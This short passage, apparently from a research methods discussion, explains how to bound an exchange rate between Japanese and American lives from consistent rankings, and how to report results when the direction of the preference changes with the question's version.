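The ranking can still give a range for the exchange rate. If one Japanese life ranks above five American lives and below twenty in every version of the question, the rate is between 5 and 20 under any curve that rises with the number of lives. If one Japanese life ranks above one American life in some versions and below it in others, the researchers should report that the direction of the preference depends on the version, and give no overall rate.
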